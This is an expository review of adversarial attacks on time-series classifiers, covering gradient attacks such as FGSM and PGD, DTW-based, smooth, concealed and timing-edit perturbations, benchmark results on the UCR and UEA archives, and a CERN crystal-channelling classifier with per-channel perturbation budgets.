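# Adversarial robustness of time-series classifiers and the generation of adversarial multivariate sequences

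## Time-series classifiers and adversarial samples

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, and a time-series classifier is a model that assigns such a sequence to one of several classes. Doctors can use these models to interpret heart recordings, and engineers can use them to detect machine faults from sensor readings. An adversarial sample is a series that someone has deliberately changed slightly, within stated limits, so that the model misclassifies it even though its correct class is the same. Researchers first observed adversarial samples in image recognition, around 2014, and the first broad test on deep time-series classifiers followed in 2019.

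### Series, channels and windows

If a thermometer in a chemical reactor records the temperature every second, 100 consecutive readings form a univariate series of length T = 100. With a pressure gauge and a flow meter added, the same 100 seconds form a multivariate series, which is a table of T = 100 rows and C = 3 columns. Each column is a channel. The label is the class the recording belongs to, such as "normal" or "blocked valve". In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) represent a dataset as an array of cases by channels by time points, with univariate data as the one-channel case. They stress that the order of the values matters because neighbouring readings depend on each other, whereas the columns of an ordinary data table need not.

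A plant's sensors produce data continuously rather than in finished recordings of 100 seconds, so the classifier reads one window, a stretch of consecutive samples, then moves on to the next. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), a study from the particle-physics laboratory CERN, concerns a classifier of this kind. Its window slides along two beam-loss signals, and at each position the classifier gives a probability for each of three classes.

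### The classifiers

The oldest method in common use is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a new series with every training series and copies the label of the closest one. Everything then depends on the distance. Euclidean distance compares the first value with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Dynamic time warping (DTW) may match the value at step i with the value at a nearby step j, so that a peak which arrives two seconds late still finds its partner. As Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, explain, a parameter limits how far apart i and j may lie, and at a limit of zero DTW becomes the Euclidean distance again. With several channels one can force all of them to share one alignment or align each separately. (DTW can also serve to limit an attack, in place of a fixed distance.)

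A fully convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis, and each filter responds to a local pattern. The network averages each filter's response over time, and a last layer turns the averages into class probabilities. A residual network, or ResNet, adds shortcuts that carry the input of a block of layers directly to the block's output. The ResNet in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) has nine convolutional layers in three blocks, with filters 8, 5 and 3 steps long in each block, and much of the later work on attacks reused it. Recurrent networks, usually LSTMs, process the series step by step and carry a memory forward. Transformers such as PatchTST cut the series into short patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the representation of the others.

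None of these families is clearly the most accurate. Middlehurst and colleagues compared the published accuracies of six classifiers on 25 multivariate datasets. ConvTran, a transformer, had the best average rank, while HIVE-COTE 2.0, an older ensemble that uses no deep network, came first on the most datasets. The difference between the two was not significant. Research on attacks has nevertheless concentrated on neural networks, largely because attacks can use their gradients.

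### The archives

Nearly all the early evidence comes from the UCR archive, which Eamonn Keogh's group at the University of California, Riverside, opened in 2002 with 16 univariate datasets. The archive grew to 85 datasets in 2015 and 128 in 2018. The archivists z-normalised the series in the 85-dataset edition by subtracting each series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a change of 0.1 is a tenth of the series' original standard deviation. If the reactor's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, that change is 0.2 °C.

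The multivariate counterpart, the UEA archive, appeared in 2018 with 30 datasets, which range from 2 channels (pen strokes) to 1,345 (bird calls). Middlehurst and colleagues have now expanded it to 133 datasets under the name Multiverse. Over 75% of these come from body movement or medical signals, and only 11 fall in the category that covers industrial and environmental sensors. Dau and colleagues acknowledge that every series in the univariate archive belongs to one of the known classes, a further weakness that matters for anyone who wants to apply results to an industrial plant. They give the example of a dataset of cricket umpires' hand signals, when in a real game the umpire makes no signal perhaps 99% of the time.

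### What makes a sample adversarial

Write f for the classifier and g for the true labelling, the answer that someone with full knowledge of the process would give. A series x′ is an adversarial sample for x, under a perturbation budget ε, if four things hold:

- f(x) = g(x): the classifier was right to begin with;
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: the change stays within the budget;
- g(x′) = g(x): the true label has not changed;
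- f(x′) ≠ g(x′): the classifier is now wrong.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) introduces a ground-truth classifier g alongside the learned classifier f. When both are linear, it shows that adversarial samples exist if the input x has a larger margin under g than under f, because a perturbation can then move x across the learned boundary without reaching the true one.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues omit the third condition and require only that the predicted label change and that the distance stay below ε. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, give an example where this omission matters. Images in both classes have a noisy left half, but the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and use only the right half. Moving an image with a black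 right half along the classifier's gradient until the predicted label flips turns that half grey and then white, which produces a real member of the other class. Similarly, raising a sensor's temperature trace far enough to trigger an "overheating" label can produce a trace that does show an overheating reactor.

The experiments below do not relabel the altered series. They assume instead that a small ε satisfies the third condition, and how well this assumption holds depends on the data. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) still describes it as an open problem that existing attacks use perturbations that may not suit every kind of time series.

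The budget also requires a distance measure. Most studies use the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single value. Under this norm, ε = 0.1 allows a change of up to 0.1 at every time step of every channel at once. As Tanay and Griffin point out for images, changing one corner pixel by ε and changing every pixel by ε count as equally large under this norm, although a human observer would not see them that way.

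### FGSM, PGD and their variants

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and is allowed to change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can use them to compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters, but may train a surrogate model to imitate the classifier and compute gradients from that instead.

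The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, which is high when the network with parameters θ gives little probability to the label y. The sign of each entry in its gradient with respect to x shows whether raising or lowering that reading would increase the loss. FGSM uses only these signs and moves every reading by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, which takes one backward pass through the network. The result is exactly the worst perturbation within the budget for a linear model such as logistic regression, but an approximation for a neural network, because FGSM treats the loss as linear around x.

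Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)))

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π brings the series back into the budget, which for the maximum norm means clipping every reading to the interval from x − ε to x + ε. The time-series literature often calls this procedure the basic iterative method (BIM) or iterative FGSM, while the name PGD tends to imply a random starting point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured from this that no attack that uses only gradients will find perturbations that raise the loss much more than PGD's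 do. Their evidence comes from two image datasets, so applying the conjecture to time series is an assumption.

Both attacks, as written, are untargeted, so any wrong class counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong class, substitutes it for y, and perturbs the series to lower the loss. The aim of a universal attack is to find a single perturbation that fools the classifier on most series in a dataset. Such an attack would suit an attacker who cannot compute anything during the attack and can only add a signal prepared beforehand.

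Studies repeatedly use two measures of success, robust accuracy and the fooling rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under a given attack and budget. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) defines the fooling rate as the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. The two do not necessarily add up to 100%. If an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 30%, the fooling rate must be at least 50%, but it can be higher because some series that were already misclassified may move to another label.

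### Why many small changes add up

Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of the 100 temperature readings by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds the products to get a score, and decides by the score's sign. The attacker may change each reading by at most 0.1. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every reading that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every reading that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the score, so together they add 1.0. If the window also holds 100 pressure and 100 flow readings, with the same weights and the same limit, the 300 changes add 3.0. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If each reading changes by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the typical shift is 0.1 for one channel and about 0.17 for three.

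Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial samples in general by how small input changes add up in a linear model. If each input can change by at most ε, the output can shift by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum can grow with every added input while ε stays the same. Long series with many channels should therefore be easier to attack than short series with few, and a test with random sensor noise should be a poor guide to robustness against attacks.

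Tanay and Griffin object that the score before the attack, which the example leaves out, also grows with the number of inputs. If every reading in a normal run lies 0.5 away from zero in the direction of its weight, one channel gives a score of 5, which the attack lowers to 4, and three channels give 15, which it lowers to 12. The score falls by a fifth in both cases, and neither label flips. Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave over 50 times as many inputs, and the perturbation that fooled a linear classifier looked as strong as before. Robustness therefore seems to depend on whether a new channel adds evidence in proportion to its weight. If a flow meter's readings have no bearing on the fault and its weights come from chance patterns in a few training runs, it lets the attacker shift the score by another 1.0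 but adds nothing reliable to the score.

The weights in the example also stay at 0.1 regardless of the number of inputs, whereas a network's initial weights are usually smaller when it has more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures at initialisation, the sum of the gradient's absolute values grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Going from one channel to three would then multiply the shift by about 1.7, not by 3. The proof covers untrained networks, and training may change the rate.

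Lastly, networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that image networks bend more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one, even within a small perturbation, and concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong if applied to the practical use of gradients, since the 2018 paper on input dimension also found that average gradient size closely tracked vulnerability in experiments. But the nonlinearity does mean that one gradient step can miss the worst perturbation by a wide margin, and the tests on time series support this.

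### The first tests on time series

Before 2019, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues knew of only one attack on a general time-series classifier. It targeted a nearest-neighbour model with DTW and had been tested on a single simulated dataset. They trained the ResNet described above on each of the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive, using the archive's training and test splits, and attacked the test series with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.1.

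Accuracy fell by an average of 43.2 points under FGSM and 56.89 under BIM. (The paper prints these as percentages, but its figures for the Beef dataset, 56.7 and 66.7, correspond to exactly 17 and 20 of the 30 test series, so they must be percentage points.) The drops were 57.9 and 70.2 points on FordA, the dataset closest to machine monitoring. Each FordA series holds 500 measurements of engine noise, and the classifier has to detect whether a certain symptom is present. At higher values of ε on FordA, FGSM stopped working well, while BIM brought accuracy almost to zero. The altered series also reduced the accuracy of a fully convolutional network whose gradients the attacks had never used, by 38.2 points for FGSM and 42.8 for BIM.

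Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, reused these trained networks for the 54 UCR datasets with more than two classes, kept ε = 0.1, and ran BIM for 10 steps of half the budget each. For the universal attack, they went through the training series one at a time. If the shared perturbation did not yet fool the network on a series, they added the smallest step along that series' gradient that made it do so, then clipped the total to the budget. They stopped at a fooling rate of 90% or after ten rounds. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of their datasets, with the mean over all 54 in the first row.

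| Dataset | No attack | Universal | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 54 datasets | 80.2 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 16.0 |
| Car | 93.3 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 0 |
| ProximalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup (bone outlines) | 83.9 | 7.8 | 42.4 | 0 |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 93.5 | 87.5 | 73.2 | 32 |
| Two_Patterns (simulated) | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 96.7 |

BIM reduced accuracy to exactly zero on 14 of the 54 datasets. The universal attack lowered accuracy on 45, and it worked with little data. On the Fish dataset, a perturbation computed from less than a tenth of the training series made the network misclassify 70% of the test series. More surprisingly, in the row of bone outlines, a single perturbation for all series did far more damage than FGSM, which computes a separate one for each. This happened on ten datasets. It should rarely happen if the networks are close to linear within the perturbation budget,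 and the large gap between FGSM and BIM also suggests that they are not. Accuracy under FGSM alone is therefore a poor guide to a classifier's robustness.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. Rathore and colleagues targeted every wrong class for each test series, and the classifier predicted the target class in 24.2% of cases with FGSM and 55.8% with BIM, averaged over the datasets. BIM succeeded in 98.7% of cases on ChlorineConcentration, which has three classes, but in only 15.1% on Adiac, which has 37.

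Both studies found the simulated datasets the most resistant. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also noticed that short series seemed harder to attack. The shortest in the archive, ItalyPowerDemand with 24 steps, was the second hardest of the 85, and on the series they plotted from it both attacks needed ε of 0.3 or more. They attributed this to the attacker having fewer points to change, which is the same reasoning as the linear argument. This may be right for such extreme cases, but length alone does not determine resistance. The bone outlines are only 80 steps long and BIM reduced accuracy on them to zero, while accuracy on Two_Patterns, with 128 steps, barely changed. The ResNet also averages over time before classifying, so each reading counts for less in a longer series.

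Rathore and colleagues then retrained the networks on a mixture of original series and FGSM samples. Mean accuracy rose from 30.6% to 70.8% under FGSM and from 16.0% to 55.6% under BIM. However, the researchers state that they generated the adversarial samples with the original networks. If that includes the test samples, the retrained networks were tested on attacks computed from the original networks' gradients, which are easier to withstand than attacks computed from their own.

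Newer architectures are still vulnerable to adversarial samples. To get baselines for their own method, Baronov and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a residual convolutional network and PatchTST on three two-class UCR datasets. Iterative FGSM with ten steps changed PatchTST's prediction on 67.4% of the test series in PowerCons, 89.3% in Strawberry and 96.9% in GunPoint. Their perturbation budget of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data is three to four times that of the earlier studies, so these results do not establish whether transformers are more or less robust than the 2019 ResNet. Three datasets are also a small sample, which can mislead. Dau and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately poor method that discards the first quarter of every series. It beat plain Euclidean distance on 19 of 85 datasets, so reporting only those 19 would have made it look like an improvement.

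Two baseline results from Baronov and colleagues show that a weak attack can easily make a classifier look robust. On GunPoint, FGSM changed the residual network's prediction for only 6.4% of the series, while the iterative version changed it for 98.9%. On PowerCons, the iterative attack fooled the LSTM on only 11.3% of the series, but a single FGSM step fooled it on 36.1%. Several steps within the same budget should do at least as well as one, so the iterative search probably got stuck. A trained network that generates perturbations without using the LSTM's gradients during the attack fooled the same classifier on 67.4% of the series.

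## What counts as a small change to a time series

The experiments above capped the largest change to any single reading, a limit that researchers borrowed from image recognition. It suits photographs fairly well because their texture hides small noise, but a sensor trace is often a smooth line with nothing to hide a change. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) changed a single value by 37.72% in a photograph and in a heartbeat recording. The change is hard to spot in the photograph but plainly visible in the recording.

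### Why norms fit badly

Suppose a sensor records a pulse, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and an attacker delays it by one step to get (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The two series differ by 1 at two positions, so the maximum difference is 1 and the Euclidean distance is √2. If the attacker instead erases the pulse, leaving (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the maximum difference is still 1 and the Euclidean distance falls to 1. A classifier that detects whether a pulse occurred should give the delayed series the same label as the original and the empty series a different one. Yet the two changes are the same size under the maximum norm, and the harmless delay is larger than the erasure under the Euclidean norm.

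Norms can also give a low value to a conspicuous change. Take a smooth curve of 1,600 readings with a standard deviation of 1, and let the attacker alternately add and subtract 0.05. This sawtooth turns a clean line into a serrated one, which an engineer would notice. Yet the mean stays the same and the variance rises by only 0.25%, so a routine check of either would find nothing. (A check that compared neighbouring readings would find the sawtooth at once.)

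Conversely, a change can be invisible to the eye but easy to detect statistically. Suppose the 1,600 readings are pure sensor noise around a known mean of zero, again with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds 0.1 to every reading. Nobody could see an offset this small, but the mean of 1,600 independent readings has a standard error of 1/√1600 = 0.025. The offset therefore puts the mean four standard errors too high, and a routine check would detect it. The usual budget of ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm allows both the sawtooth and the offset. A better definition of a small change should rule out at least one of them.

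### Elastic distances

The right distance depends on which changes leave the class the same, as *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) points out. If the timing of a pulse is irrelevant, the distance should ignore delays, and DTW is the usual choice. To compare two series x and z, DTW fills in a table in which C(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i readings of x with the first j readings of z:

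C(i, j) = |xᵢ − zⱼ| + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

The three options in the minimum let the match advance in x alone, in z alone, or in both. The distance is the last entry of the table. For the pulse and its delayed copy, the table looks like this:

| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 0 | z₃ = 0 | z₄ = 1 | z₅ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
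| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₅ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The DTW distance is 0, because x₂ can match both z₂ and z₃, which lines up the two pulses. However, the distance between (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) is also 0, because the single 1 can match all three 1s. This second change is easy to notice, and it triples the mean. If the series records a valve that should open for one second, a valve that stays open for three may well be faulty. Limiting how far apart matched readings can be does not separate the two changes, since both need a shift of only one step.

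Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial sample crafting for time series classification with elastic similarity measures*, attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers that compare series using DTW. Picking the single closest series gives no useful gradient, so they replaced that choice with a softmax, which gives each training series a weight that falls smoothly as its DTW distance grows. They then searched for the best trade-offs between distortion and the probability of fooling the model. Only delaying a series should hardly affect such a classifier, so the attacker has to change the values of the readings.

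Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, moved DTW into the budget. They allow an altered series x′ if DTW(x, x′) ≤ δ. Because it would be slow to compute the best alignment again after every gradient step, they draw one alignment P at random, keep it fixed and minimise

L(x′) = L_label(x′) + α₁ · dist_P(x, x′) − α₂ · dist_diag(x, x′)

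The first term falls as the classifier's output moves towards the attacker's target class. In the second term, dist_P is the sum of the differences between the readings that P matches. The DTW distance is the smallest such sum over all alignments, so dist_P is never smaller than the DTW distance, and keeping dist_P below δ keeps the series within the budget. The last term is the same sum without warping. It is subtracted, so the loss is lower for samples that are far from the original in the ordinary sense, which a norm budget would exclude.

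Belkhouja and colleagues tested the attack mainly on five multivariate datasets. When the attack had access to a convolutional network's parameters, it made the network assign the target label to every series. They also tested the adversarial series on LSTMs that the attack could not access, and these LSTMs predicted the target class for 65% to 98% of the series, depending on the dataset. The 97% on the Atrial Fibrillation dataset means little, since that LSTM was only 26% accurate on unaltered series. The researchers had to keep the random alignment away from the corners of the table, because an alignment that matched a few readings with very many produced a series that no longer resembled the original.

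It is less clear that a DTW budget protects the true label better than a norm budget does. In WISDM, a set of movement recordings, some series from different classes lie within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other, while FGSM and PGD need a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series. A norm budget large enough for these attacks can therefore include real members of another class. But Belkhouja and colleagues also prove that a DTW budget contains every series in the Euclidean budget of the same size, because the alignments DTW allows include the one without warping. So the DTW budget also contains those members of the other class, and it contains the sawtooth and the offset whenever the Euclidean budget does.

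DTW could still be the better choice if the classes lie further apart under DTW, because an attack could then fool the classifier before the series reaches another class. A plot of one dataset in the paper suggests that they do, but the accuracy figures for another, Epilepsy, suggest the opposite. A nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW was right on only 56% of the Epilepsy test series, against 95% for the convolutional network. It was wrong on the rest because the closest training series under DTW belonged to another class.

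### Smooth and concealed perturbations

Since an elastic budget does not exclude jitter, other researchers have restricted the shape of the perturbation directly. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and Devanne (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, investigated smooth perturbations. Their attack includes a penalty of the "fused lasso" type, according to Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*. If δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, the smoothness part of such a penalty usually has the form

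R(δ) = Σₜ |δₜ₊₁ − δₜ|

The sawtooth jumps by 0.1 at each of 1,599 steps, which gives R = 159.9. The offset never jumps, so R = 0. The penalty therefore discourages the sawtooth, which a person would notice, but not the offset, which a check of the mean would detect. It also does not help with delays, because delaying the pulse gives a higher R (4) than erasing it (2).

Sokerin and colleagues use a second network instead, a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that someone has attacked a series. They train it on original and attacked series, starting with strong attacks. Whenever D is more than 90% accurate, they reduce the attack's strength by a fifth and continue training, so that D learns to recognise fainter perturbations. They then freeze D and attack the classifier f with steps of the form

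xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + ε · sign(∇ₓ[L(f(xₖ), y) − α log D(xₖ)])

The first term in the brackets rises as f gets worse at predicting the true class y, and the second rises as D becomes less likely to flag the series. The weight α sets the balance between them. Here ε is the size of a single step, and the formula does not project the series back into a budget for the total change. A reading could therefore move by 1.2 after 40 steps of 0.03, with only the discriminator term to discourage it.

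They tested this on six univariate UCR datasets and four architectures, including PatchTST. In the table, efficiency is 1 minus the classifier's F1 score on the attacked series, and concealability is 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. The last two rows differ only in how the attack combines the two losses.

| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
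|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Discriminator, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Discriminator, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

The smoothness penalty makes the attack much harder to detect but considerably reduces its efficiency, while the discriminator seems to do better on both. This comparison probably favours the discriminator too much, because the one that measures concealability appears to be the same one whose gradient guided the attack. In that case, a high score mainly shows that an attacker can fool a second network in the same way as the first. Sokerin and colleagues also trained the discriminators only on attacks without concealment, whereas a defender could retrain them on concealed samples. The method worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that adds random changes and keeps those that help.

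The changes this approach rules out depend on the discriminator's training data. Jitter is typical of gradient attacks, so a discriminator trained on those attacks should flag the sawtooth. It may well miss the offset, because nothing in its training data resembles a constant shift. An attacker who relies on the discriminator could then produce a series that passes it but fails a simple check of the mean.

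### Closeness to the true class

The definitions so far compare the altered series with its own original. Wang and colleagues compare it with whole classes. Suppose that a series belongs to class i and that the attack makes the classifier assign it to class j. Let mᵢ be the mean of all test series in class i, and dᵢ their average distance from that mean. The "camouflage coefficient" of the altered series is

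C(x′) = (‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ)

If the coefficient is below 1, the altered series is still closer to its true class than to the wrong one, relative to how spread out each class is. If it is above 1, Wang and colleagues consider the attack partly failed, because the series now resembles the class that the classifier assigned. Most studies assume that the true label stays the same, and the coefficient is an attempt to test this.

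The TSFool attack exploits mistakes that a recurrent network already makes. It looks for a series that the network misclassifies even though the readings are typical of the series' true class. To find one, it builds a simpler model of the network that groups inputs by their raw values, then picks a series that this model classifies correctly and the network does not. TSFool then takes the nearest correctly classified series of the same true class and moves it towards the misclassified one. It stops just before the predicted label changes, then adds a little random noise to change it.

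The preprint *TSFool* (2022) reports an average coefficient of 0.81 for its method over ten univariate UCR datasets, compared with 0.99 for PGD and 1.08 for FGSM. Wang and colleagues also ran two studies with 65 volunteers and report that the coefficient reflects what people notice. TSFool's coefficient varied widely between datasets. It was 0.63 on the heartbeats of ECG200 and 1.60 on DPOAG, a set of bone outlines, where the typical sample had partly failed by the researchers' own criterion.

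TSFool's success rate may also be less impressive than it looks. It averaged 87.8%, against 76.8% for PGD. On ECG200, which has two classes, three of the rival attacks succeeded on exactly 74% of the series, which is also the classifier's accuracy. This would happen if those attacks flipped every prediction and a success meant a wrong final label, because flipping the 26% of predictions that were already wrong would correct them. TSFool reached 94.3% on ECG200, but it starts only from correctly classified series that it selects, so this 74% limit does not apply to it. Wang and colleagues say their conclusions hold when all the attacks use the same starting series. Still, the method needs a classifier that makes mistakes, and the one for ECG200 made many.

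A more basic problem is that the mean of a class may not resemble any of its members. For example, if a class consists of single pulses that occur equally often at each of five positions, its mean is 0.2 at every step, and every pulse lies about 0.89 from that mean. A flat series at 0.2 equals the mean and gets a coefficient of 0, the best possible value, although it contains no pulse. The offset also barely changes the coefficient. If the noise series belongs to a class whose mean is zero, its typical distance from the mean is 40, and the offset raises this to 40.2. The sawtooth adds even less to the squared distance.

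### Editing the timing

An attacker can also change the timing of a series instead of its values. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* applies this idea to the path of a pen, which the classifier receives as a sequence of two-dimensional points. Each round of the attack inserts one point halfway between two neighbours and deletes one point elsewhere, so the sequence stays the same length. The attack uses the network's gradients and internal activations to estimate how much each point supports the correct label. It inserts the new point where this support is weakest and deletes the interior point with the strongest support. It repeats this until the predicted label changes or the attack reaches a fixed limit.

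Inserting a point midway between two neighbours, or deleting a point, is usually a small change under DTW. The inserted point can match either neighbour, so it adds at most half the gap between them to the DTW distance. A deletion adds at most the distance from the deleted point to its nearer neighbour. Both amounts are small on a smooth, densely sampled path. These edits also cannot create an offset, or a sawtooth on a smooth curve, because an inserted value always lies between its neighbours.

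The researchers computed the edits on a convolutional network and then tested the same altered characters on other networks, including a transformer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for digits and for a dataset of 3,755 Chinese characters. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes the label.

| Attack | Digits, attacked network | Digits, transformer | Chinese, attacked network | Chinese, transformer |
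|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 96.3 |
| BIM | 10.9 | 91.3 | 53.5 | 90.4 |
| CW | 0.7 | 97.1 | 0.7 | 93.0 |
| Temporal editing | 25.5 | 68.8 | 29.2 | 47.9 |

CW is far more damaging to the network whose gradients it uses but barely affects the transformer, whereas temporal editing halves the transformer's accuracy on Chinese characters. The attacks did not share a perturbation budget, so part of temporal editing's advantage here may come from making larger changes. The edited digits, drawn as images, had an average structural similarity of 0.746 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Some characters changed label after a single insertion and deletion and looked almost the same as before. The researchers have not yet tested the samples on human readers.

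Handwriting is a favourable case for deleting points because people read the ink, which does not show when the pen reached each point. A person may see no difference after a deletion even though a check of pen speed finds one, because the deletion leaves a gap about twice as long as its neighbours. Conversely, several deletions at a corner can visibly round it off while hardly changing the average position of the points. On a temperature trace, time is the horizontal axis, so the same edits move visible features and can even remove them. In (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the point that best supports the label "pulse" is presumably the 1, so the attack would delete it first. Deletion therefore preserves the true label only if the sampling is dense enough that no event depends on a single reading.

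### Signals that nobody looks at

Most of this work aims at changes that people would not notice. In an industrial plant, however, software may read thousands of windows an hour, and nobody looks at most of them. An attack could succeed there even if it added a visible sawtooth to the signal, so a test limited to invisible changes could make the classifier look safer than it is. The true label in a plant also depends on physical facts, such as whether a valve is blocked, and not on how the pressure trace looks to a person. In image recognition, human perception and the true label largely coincide, because the label of a photograph is usually what people see in it.

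However, visible changes are often easy for software to detect as well. Sokerin and colleagues' discriminators detected iterative FGSM attacks with an average F1 score of about 0.76. They also cite a 2020 detector that used measures from information theory and chaos theory and reached up to 97% accuracy on FGSM and BIM samples from UCR datasets. An engineer may well also look at the recording after an accident or a false alarm, and an obvious sawtooth would suggest tampering.

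This reply gives some reason to care about visibility, but only as a rough substitute for detection, and the offset shows that the two can differ. For signals that only software reads, it seems better to state which checks an altered series must pass and to allow any change that passes them and keeps the true label. In a plant that monitors only the mean and variance, the sawtooth would then count as a small change and the offset would not. If the software only compares neighbouring readings, the reverse is true. The physics of the plant and the preprocessing also limit which changes are possible. Belkhouja and Doppa have also developed a framework based on statistical features, with certified robustness.

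## Several channels, normalisation and sliding windows

A perturbation is feasible if the sensors, the physics of the process and the preprocessing could actually produce it. Limiting its size does not guarantee this. With a budget of 0.1 per reading, an attacker may raise a reactor's temperature trace while lowering its pressure trace, even if the two always rise together. The attacker may also raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next, overlapping window, although the sensor recorded it only once. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* measures how much such restrictions matter for a classifier that CERN has put into operation.

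### The classifier at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider sends beams of protons or heavy ions around a 27 km ring. Particles that stray from the beam can damage equipment or heat a superconducting magnet until it stops superconducting. Bent crystals deflect these particles into an absorber, but only within a narrow range of angles. To find the right angle, operators rotate the crystal and watch two beam-loss monitors. When the crystal begins to guide particles, which physicists call channelling, the losses beside the crystal fall and the losses at the absorber rise to a sharp peak.

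A convolutional network helps the operators by classifying each window of the two signals as "no channeling", "channeling" or "partial well", a weaker, unwanted effect. Experts labelled 1,689 examples for its developers. Before classification, the software z-normalises each channel using that window's own mean and standard deviation. It then pads the front of the window with zeros to reach 630 steps, so that one network can process windows of different lengths. According to CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC*, engineers built the model into the software that controls the crystal's rotating mount, and it detected channelling in real operation with lead-ion beams.

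The perturbations in the CERN study represent electronic noise and beam fluctuations, not sabotage, and the study uses the attack to search for the most harmful noise within plausible limits. Classification errors mostly reduce performance and waste time. A false "channeling" result can end the scan at a poor angle, and failing to detect channeling can force the operators to scan again.

### A shared component and a component per channel

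A fluctuation in the beam reaches both monitors at once, whereas electronic noise affects each separately. The study therefore builds the perturbation from two parts:

δ(t, c) = ε_com(c) · u(t) + ε_ind(c) · v(t, c)

Here t is the time step and c is the channel. The attack chooses u and v freely between −1 and 1. Since u does not depend on c, the shared part has the same shape in both channels, while v can differ between them. Each channel has its own shared and individual budgets, ε_com(c) and ε_ind(c), and a reading can change by at most their sum. The researchers set the shared budget to 0.10 and the individual budget to 0.02 of the channel's standard deviation within the window. They based these values on the noise in normal recordings and consider them a conservative upper bound.

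To see why each channel needs its own budget, suppose that one monitor's readings have a standard deviation of 50 and the other's have a standard deviation of 2. A single budget of 6 for both allows a change of 0.12 standard deviations in the first channel, but 3 standard deviations in the second. The attack could then practically rewrite the quiet channel, and the classifier would look fragile because of changes that this monitor's noise could never cause. Lowering the common budget to 0.24 solves the problem in the quiet channel but leaves almost no room in the loud one, so the classifier would look too robust. Separate budgets of 6 and 0.24 avoid both errors. They can also describe an attacker who controls only some of the sensors, since the budgets of the others are then zero. (Researchers have tested attacks on a single process variable in industrial fault classifiers.)

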